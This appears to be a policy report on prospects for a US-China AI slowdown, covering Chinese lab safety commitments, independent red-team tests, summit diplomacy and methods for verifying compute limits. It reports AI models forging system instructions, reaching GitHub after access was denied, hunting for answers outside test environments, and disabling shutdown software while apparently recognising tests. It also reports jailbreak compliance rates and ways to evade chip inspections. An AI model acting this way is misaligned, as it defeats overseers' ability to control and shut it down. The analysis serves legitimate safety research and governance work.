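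The Chinese commitments closely resemble the pledge that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The one large difference Singer identifies is that the Chinese commitments contain no red lines. The Seoul signatories promised to set red lines for severe risks and to decide in advance what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, has made both sets of promises.

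| Item | Chinese companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe risks | Promised in 2024 | Promised in Seoul |
| Published test results | Rare | Usual for flagship models |
| Red lines | None in the 2024 commitments | Promised in Seoul |
| Stopping if risks are too high | Only Zhipu, in Seoul | Promised in Seoul |
| Safeguards for open weights | Promised in 2024 | No specific promise in Seoul |
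| Telling the public about incidents | No legal duty, some details in technical papers | No general federal duty, some voluntary accounts |

Neither set of promises is legally binding, and each company in Seoul kept the right to define its own red lines. Still, an American lab that refused to stop at a red line would be breaking a promise that most Chinese labs have not made.

The closest Chinese equivalent is a frontier risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It divides models into three zones. A developer can release a green model with routine monitoring, needs stronger safeguards for a yellow one, and should suspend development or deployment of a red one. When the laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models on seven risks, including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception, it placed none in the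 red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade people. A pause could use these zones, but companies are not required to follow the framework.

### What the companies publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 model releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), only nine of which had results by launch day, according to a Reuters story relayed by Arab 48 (2026). A result had to be a number or a substantive finding about that model, so general statements about safe training did not count. The figure is low partly because SemiAnalysis counted different sizes of the same model separately. The firm also cautioned that a company may have run tests without publishing them.

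Companies disclose accidents unevenly as well. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched the technical papers that Chinese labs published in 2026. DeepSeek was the most forthcoming. It reported that its model had tried to forge system instructions, brought down internal systems and reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the lab had denied it access. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems, but left out the model's tendency to look for answers outside its test environment.

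A 2025 Chinese regulation requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American federal law has no general duty to tell the public either, and OpenAI gave its account of the July attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. But Chinese officials can more easily block the other ways the public could learn of an incident. Zhipu removed its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and said that future findings would go through state databases. Under a pause, foreign governments would need more information than the labs choose to publish.

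### What independent tests have found

Outside testers have mostly found that Chinese models trail the best American ones in dangerous skills and refuse fewer dangerous requests. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used publicly known tricks to get round the safeguards, the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100 per cent of harmful requests and the American models with 5 to 12 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

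CAISI's July 2026 test of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had mixed results. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, compared with 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried could hijack it while it worked as an agent.

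The nonprofit SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was stronger. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but never gained full control of a target, which the best American models did in about 20 of the 41 cases. UK AISI and CAISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.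 The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls, so Chinese readers have reason to be cautious about its findings. But a Chinese group has also found problems. Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The model was safer than earlier versions, but when it learned it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut that to 2 per cent. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

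The companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Fangcun's results. Before CAISI's report, Zhipu had claimed that GLM-5.2 performed roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that it could not have seen in training.

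These results are already out of date. Moonshot itself reports that K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is a large jump from K3's 32 per cent, though its exact size is uncertain because Moonshot may have tested K3.1 Pro differently.

### Why open weights make a pause harder

A pause could stop companies from publishing new model weights, but it could not retrieve weights already published, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

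Work on published models could also continue. Zhipu got all of GLM-5.3's gains in programming and agent work by further training GLM-5.2, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 in much the same way, and the new model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's own test of hacking skill, up from K3's 33 per cent. A pause that covered only pretraining would have allowed both releases, so an effective one would need to limit further training too. Further training is harder to detect than pretraining, and the people doing it need not be in China or work for the original developer.

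Refining K3.1 Pro during a pause would still take a lot of hardware. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Even the compressed version would fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips before any training, and a large refinement run takes many more. Only companies, governments and well-funded groups with access to a data centre could therefore carry on, though there are many more of these than labs that can train a frontier model.

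Developers have tried to make open models less dangerous before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, as it announced at the model's launch in October, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says the model would otherwise have scored 90.5 per cent on its hacking test rather than 81. The filtering therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase since K3. Colville concludes that filtering slows such gains but does not stop them if general coding ability keeps improving. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) points out that Moonshot's figures come from a launch post and that outsiders could not check them until the weights appeared.

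A ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models would narrow this gap, but it would mainly affect Chinese companies, since the leading American labs already keep theirs private. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return.

### What openness offers in exchange

The best-known example of the benefits is Hugging Face's use of a less restricted Chinese model against OpenAI's agents. According to The Indian Express, Clément Delangue told the Security Council, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." Safeguards that stop a model from analysing an attack can hinder a defender, and a company under attack has no time to apply for special access.

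Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in this debate. The same lack of restrictions also helps attackers. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Closed models do not entirely prevent such misuse. NDTV Profit describes a hacker who used an older Claude model alongside DeepSeek and Kimi to attack as many as 100 organisations.

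Open models also spread power. Moonshot argues that publishing K3.1 Pro gives defenders everywhere tools that would otherwise stay in a few private systems. This is a good argument against letting a handful of American companies decide who may use advanced AI. It is a weaker argument against a pause, because a pause would leave every published model in use. Hugging Face could have defended itself with the same Chinese model if all frontier training had stopped the month before. A pause would deny the next, better model to defenders and attackers alike.

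### Have the companies said anything about slowing down?

No large Chinese AI company appears to have said publicly whether it would join a slowdown. The experts who rejected the idea in Hong Kong were academics and government advisers. The closest evidence of a company's view is the opinion of one DeepSeek engineer who worked on the V4.1 models. He told Nikkei that he rejected the idea because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His objection concerns who would control AI rather than how dangerous it is.

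Others have spoken about the danger without discussing the pace of development. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would become skilled enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. Tencent had just reduced the hacking abilities of its own Hy4 model. At the World Internet Conference, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that open source could make safety problems worse and said the lab was considering restricting some capabilities. ByteDance has set up a new safety department, according to AI Safety in China. But Tang Jie of Zhipu has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as the company's goals, and a pause would obstruct both.

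Silence is probably the safest course for a company whose government has criticised the American proposal, so we can infer little from it about what executives think. If Beijing's position changed, the industry alliance would be a natural place to see the first sign. Singer points out that the alliance's self-discipline pledge of 2019 and 2020 came before China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A new pledge that included red lines could be a step towards limits on training.

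## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials also say the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of this slows AI development, and the US government is as much an obstacle to a slowdown as the Chinese government.

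### Why Washington refuses to slow down

Within three days of Amodei's first essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

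He went further on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where he rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). But he conceded that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

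Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the main American official in the AI talks with China, gives two reasons for keeping the American lead in AI. He has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also told CNBC the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. The second reason is partly right, since a defender benefits from having a stronger model than the attacker. But the lead gave no protection in July, when the attacking agents belonged to an American lab.

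Bessent's reasons count against a Western-only slowdown, but much less against a global one, because the American lead would last longer if both countries slowed equally. The administration objects to a global slowdown on other grounds. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. His objection does not entirely rule out a treaty between the two governments, which would not need a global regulator. Trump's opposition to anything that might stifle AI is a bigger obstacle to such a treaty.

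Some companies have also lobbied against restraint. Aditya Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's essay a month later.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments agreed in November 2023, under President Biden, to hold formal talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials.

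The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, suggests that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the new talks of 2026. It is a political promise with no means of verification. It also leaves open how far AI may shape the decision, for example by analysing radar data and alerting a president to incoming missiles.

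The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on how the channel was staffed. A former Biden official said he told Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but they "didn't seem particularly interested", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model powerful enough to alarm both governments. Officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May.

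On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, a commitment that Zhu (2026) describes in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news, the White House had not confirmed the agreement by then. Trump did tell Fox News that he and Xi had discussed the subject.

This agreement committed the two sides only to meet. They already had two regular channels for talks, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) traces to the presidents' meeting in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the economic one, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, lead the political one. The White House assigned the AI talks to Bessent.

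Before the first session, the consultant Paul Triolo expected officials to agree on little more than basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Agreeing on those terms would still help, because a slowdown needs a shared definition of the models it covers.

### Washington, September 2026

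During Xi's visit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the channel might matter more in the long run than the tariff truce the presidents extended during the visit.

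The incident channel is the most practical measure the two countries have agreed on. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company in July instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might have mistaken an accident for an American attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warns that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, also fears that officials could misread a cyber incident caused by AI as deliberate escalation.

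Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Before the summit, American negotiators proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which is a broad category. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asks whether the term includes a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon.

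Wu also asks who staffs each end of the line. A channel works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would also need people who understand the technology and have the authority to speak for their government within hours.

Even with a well-staffed channel, each government could share only what it knew. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not acknowledge until the victim had gone public, the channel would work only if labs detected their own accidents and told officials quickly.

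VOA reported that Bessent described the plans for the channel again in a speech on 10 November but did not say whether it was operational. Neither government appears to have confirmed since then that the channel is open.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip controls.

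Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The guardrails therefore require nothing of either side.

Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This covers more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether one person's approval of a whole operation would be enough,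 or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. A person who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in the decisions but has little control over them.

The official accounts of the three summits of 2026 differ in ways that matter.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | No confirmation of a dialogue when China announced it | The presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI |
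| **Washington, September** | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| **Shenzhen, November** | "Minimum guardrails" (Trump), and humans involved in major military decisions (Bessent) | Both countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The two accounts of the September summit differ only in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese Foreign Ministry kept "artificial intelligence". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. In a binding agreement, that ambiguity could lead the two sides to disagree about which systems it covered.

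The gap between the American and Chinese accounts after Shenzhen is more serious. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Centrum.cz notes that the ministry did not mention limits on military systems, and EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the ministry's account. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is close to Xi's public statements. But so far only the American side has announced a military commitment, so Beijing could later deny having made it.

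The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two presidents have urgent trade issues to settle, including a tariff truce that expires on 10 January. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any progress on AI is therefore more likely to come from the presidents' meeting than from the summit's joint declaration.

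### Amodei's four levels of agreement

In his September essay, Amodei set out four increasingly demanding levels of possible agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes them as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, testing of powerful models before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause.

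| Level | Closest thing the two countries have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Ban on AI help with biological weapons** | Both belong to the treaty that bans the weapons themselves | Any promise about AI |
| **2. Testing before release** | A plan to exchange testing methods | A duty to test, and to hold back a model that fails |
| **3. Speed limit on recursive self-improvement** | Nothing | An agreed limit and a way to measure it |
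| **4. Full pause** | Nothing | Willingness in either government |

The existing agreements therefore fall short of even the first level. Exchanging testing methods could prepare for the second, but a country could take part and still release untested models. The promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions are outside Amodei's scale because they restrict how armed forces use AI, not what labs may build or release.

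Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, but the first level would require more of Chinese labs than of American ones, because users can strip the safeguards from the open-weight models that Chinese labs publish. To keep such a promise, Beijing might have to stop labs from publishing the weights of models that contain too much knowledge of biology, or make labs remove that knowledge first.

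The second level, testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks, would build on China's existing checks on public chatbots, which focus mostly on content, and on CAISI's tests of American and Chinese models. Agreeing on what happens when a model fails would be the hard part.

A speed limit could be a waiting period. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Suppose a lab needs 90 days of work with its newest model to build a better one, and can do nothing useful while it waits. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 104 days, or by about 16 per cent, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 150 and 180 days, up to twice the original time. The real effect would be smaller, because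 researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Amodei's precedent for this third level is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped strategic missiles. Sinha objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. A waiting period is somewhat easier to define than a rate, though an inspector would still have to know when a lab first used a model for research. Amodei considers a full pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

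Amodei argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits. Yet he also fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he is right about both, the more ambitious agreements would come too late for the danger he considers most urgent. The first two levels would then deserve more effort now than the chip controls meant to prepare for the others.

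### Do the talks lead to a deal or replace one?

Supporters of the talks can find encouragement in the Cold War. In 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and in 1972 they signed their first limits on strategic missiles. The officials who negotiated those limits had spent years in contact with each other. On this reading, the AI incident channel is an early step towards something stronger. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the process took nine years and by the end both governments wanted a limit.

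Talks are also more likely to help if the two governments think they are in a coordination game, where honest reports of accidents and regular contact can build the trust that a joint slowdown needs. Better contact changes little if they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the statements by Trump and Bessent suggest that the US government sees the situation as closer to that.

The opposite view is that talks let both leaders appear to act on AI while avoiding any limits. Trump welcomed undefined guardrails and rejected global regulation on the same day in Shenzhen, which supports this view. Both presidents also want stable relations for trade, so they have a reason to keep talking even if the talks achieve nothing on AI.

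But talks can take the place of a slowdown agreement only if such an agreement would otherwise be possible, and neither government has offered one. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump approves of the talks partly because Trump is confident the United States is ahead. Cancelling the talks would probably not make a slowdown more likely, and it would remove the only planned way for one side to explain an accident before the other retaliates.

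The greater risk is that the talks will lapse again, as the Geneva channel did. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while they were both in charge. Trump has about two years left in office, and a dialogue that depends on their friendship may not survive his departure. Permanent officials with named counterparts could carry it into the next administration.

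Brookings lists questions the two sides need to address, including who takes part, how to treat open-source models, and how the talks relate to chip controls. Negotiators designing a slowdown would face the same questions. Written answers to any of them would be better evidence of progress than a fourth friendly summit.

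## Could each side check that the other had slowed down?

Each government could probably detect a very large training run in the other country, because the run would need tens of thousands of chips in buildings that analysts can find on satellite images. Each would struggle to detect a small run, a well-disguised site, or a lab that did AI research on chips it claimed to be using to serve customers. Inspectors in other fields already use some of the tools that would help, but most of the others need years of development.

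The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Aditya Sinha wrote in The New Indian Express that the treaty "banned only what could be seen". An AI agreement may likewise be able to limit only what other countries can detect.

### What outsiders can see

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the claims to check could be about a training run, its safety tests, how a model is used or how large a lab's computing resources are. Some of these claims are much easier to check than others.

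| What the agreement limits | What outsiders can observe | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips held** | Large data centres, most chip sales | Small or disguised sites, smuggled chips |
| **Compute per training run** | The size of the site | Whether its chips are training a model or serving customers |
| **Research activity** | Publications, hiring | Experiments and the work of AI agents inside a lab |
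| **Release** | Public products, published weights | Internal use and secret deployment |

A limit on release is the easiest to check but also easy to evade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest developer might recognise when outsiders were testing its public product and fake the results.

To verify limits on compute, inspectors must confirm that a country is using its declared chips as it says and that it has no others. A country that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if the country can hide a large one.

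### How many chips does a run need?

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, according to figures in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Chips spend much of their time in training waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that a lab gets 40 per cent of the maximum, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), one chip then performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Dividing the total operations in a training run by this number gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 90 days.

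| Operations in the run | H100s needed for 90 days | Electricity | What the site might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10<sup>27</sup>** | 320,000 | 320 MW | A huge data-centre campus |
| **10<sup>26</sup>** | 32,000 | 32 MW | A large data centre with its own cooling plant |
| **10<sup>25</sup>** | 3,200 | 3 MW | A building with the same chillers as a hospital |
| **10<sup>24</sup>** | 320 | 0.3 MW | Three or four shipping containers |

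The electricity figures assume about one kilowatt per chip, following Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include a strict limit on training. Two set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and one at 10<sup>24</sup>. The stricter the limit, the smaller the site a cheat would need to hide.

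A lab that cheated could also train more slowly, using fewer chips. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations spread over a year would need only about 8,000 chips. The lab could also divide the chips among several sites, although training across distant sites is harder.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take a quarter as many in two years, and 8,000 chips could train it in 90 days. Under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, a lab could then legally build much stronger models than the negotiators intended to allow. To prevent this, the negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and the site needed to cheat would keep getting smaller.

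### Satellites and electricity meters

Data centres stand out from above mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, and the cooling towers or large chillers it needs are unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hotel's or supermarket's. A 100-chip facility fits into a 12-metre container.

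An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer shows the same pattern. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The test was small and used public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

Electricity records could also help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power, while most businesses use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern of use, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation, and a state that wanted to cheat could falsify the records or generate its own power.

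Satellite monitoring is available today and needs nobody's permission. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed it and forbade the parties to interfere with it. But a government that wanted to conceal a site would put it underground or inside an ordinary factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Teague and colleagues consider a data centre on the seabed less likely than one underground or in a factory, largely because technicians constantly need to reach the equipment during a big training run.

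### Registers of chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for the buildings that house them. Chips come from a handful of factories, and a chip counts towards a limit wherever its owner installs it. Each country would declare the chips it already has, inspectors would check the declaration, and a register would record every new chip's movement from the factory to a monitored data centre.

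Existing chips are harder to check than new ones, because nobody knows where all of them are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave around a million untraced. If these were all H100s, they could carry out about 30 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the same time. They are probably scattered among many owners, so this is an upper bound on what one cheat could do.

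No international register of chips exists. The US government could start one for the chips it controls, but covering Chinese production would also require inspectors in Chinese chip factories or trustworthy records from them.

With a register, inspectors could check chips at random. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method in which an official picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. An owner who has secretly moved the chips to another country will probably miss the deadline.

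Random checks work much better against large diversions. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and moved 32,000 of them to a secret site. Inspectors would need to ask for about 93 chips at random to have a 95 per cent chance of naming at least one that is missing. If the country has moved only 320, they would need to ask for about 9,400.

### Inspections and location checks

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to show whether anyone removes equipment. The American government already inspects some buyers of controlled chips. But inspectors can be fooled. In the Supermicro smuggling case, American prosecutors say the defendants filled a site with non-working replica servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.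 Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that machines run and verify the identity of everyone who shows them around.

Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage in real time. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

Visits to declared sites also have a poor record against secret programmes. In the late 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and missed its clandestine weapons programme. Short-notice inspections anywhere in a country would help. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand such inspections, and the inspected state may not refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

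Timing a chip's replies can also help to show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because the owner may have delayed it. Someone who extracted the key could reply from another machine, and someone who controlled the server could fake the measurement.

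Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost less than $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have tested a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported advanced chips, though no such check would show what a chip was computing.

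### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre's operator could show that it has not trained a forbidden model by accounting for its chips' time. It would record what every chip did, let inspectors test the records, and show that the unexplained time was too short to train such a model.

A lower limit on the size of training runs requires inspectors to account for more of a site's chip time. A site with 100,000 H100s has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day period, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations uses about 2.9 million of them. Inspectors can rule out such a run if they verify slightly more than 68 per cent of the chips' time. To rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, they would have to verify more than 99.7 per cent.

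The operator could falsify the records, so inspectors would repeat part of the training. During training, a lab saves copies of the model at intervals. An inspector could choose one at random, resume training from it with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. This needs a computing centre that both countries trust with a lab's secrets, and no such centre exists. Researchers also have technical problems to solve, such as how to detect code and data designed to deceive the test.

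Baker and colleagues describe three ways to gather independent evidence:

- **Security features inside the chip** could log its activity. They would reveal the most, but both countries would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and owners might have to replace older chips.
- **Network taps** would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing machines, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.
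- **Sensors** would measure power use and other physical signals to estimate how much computing had taken place. They are too imprecise to reveal small amounts of undeclared work.

A cheaper approach is to make chips unsuitable for large training runs. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip used to answer customers' questions only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to install and guard the restrictions, but would not have to see any code.

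It is uncertain how well this would work against a skilled cheat. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* also considers frequently wiping the chips' memory and recomputing a sample of their answers. It concludes that training would hardly slow without reliable versions of such checks, and that none is obviously feasible at short notice.

### Staff, whistleblowers and evaluators

People who work in a lab may know about violations that sensors cannot detect. Governments could protect and reward staff who report violations, and inspectors could interview researchers and compare their accounts. Neither method needs new technology. Scher models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers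 and their families.

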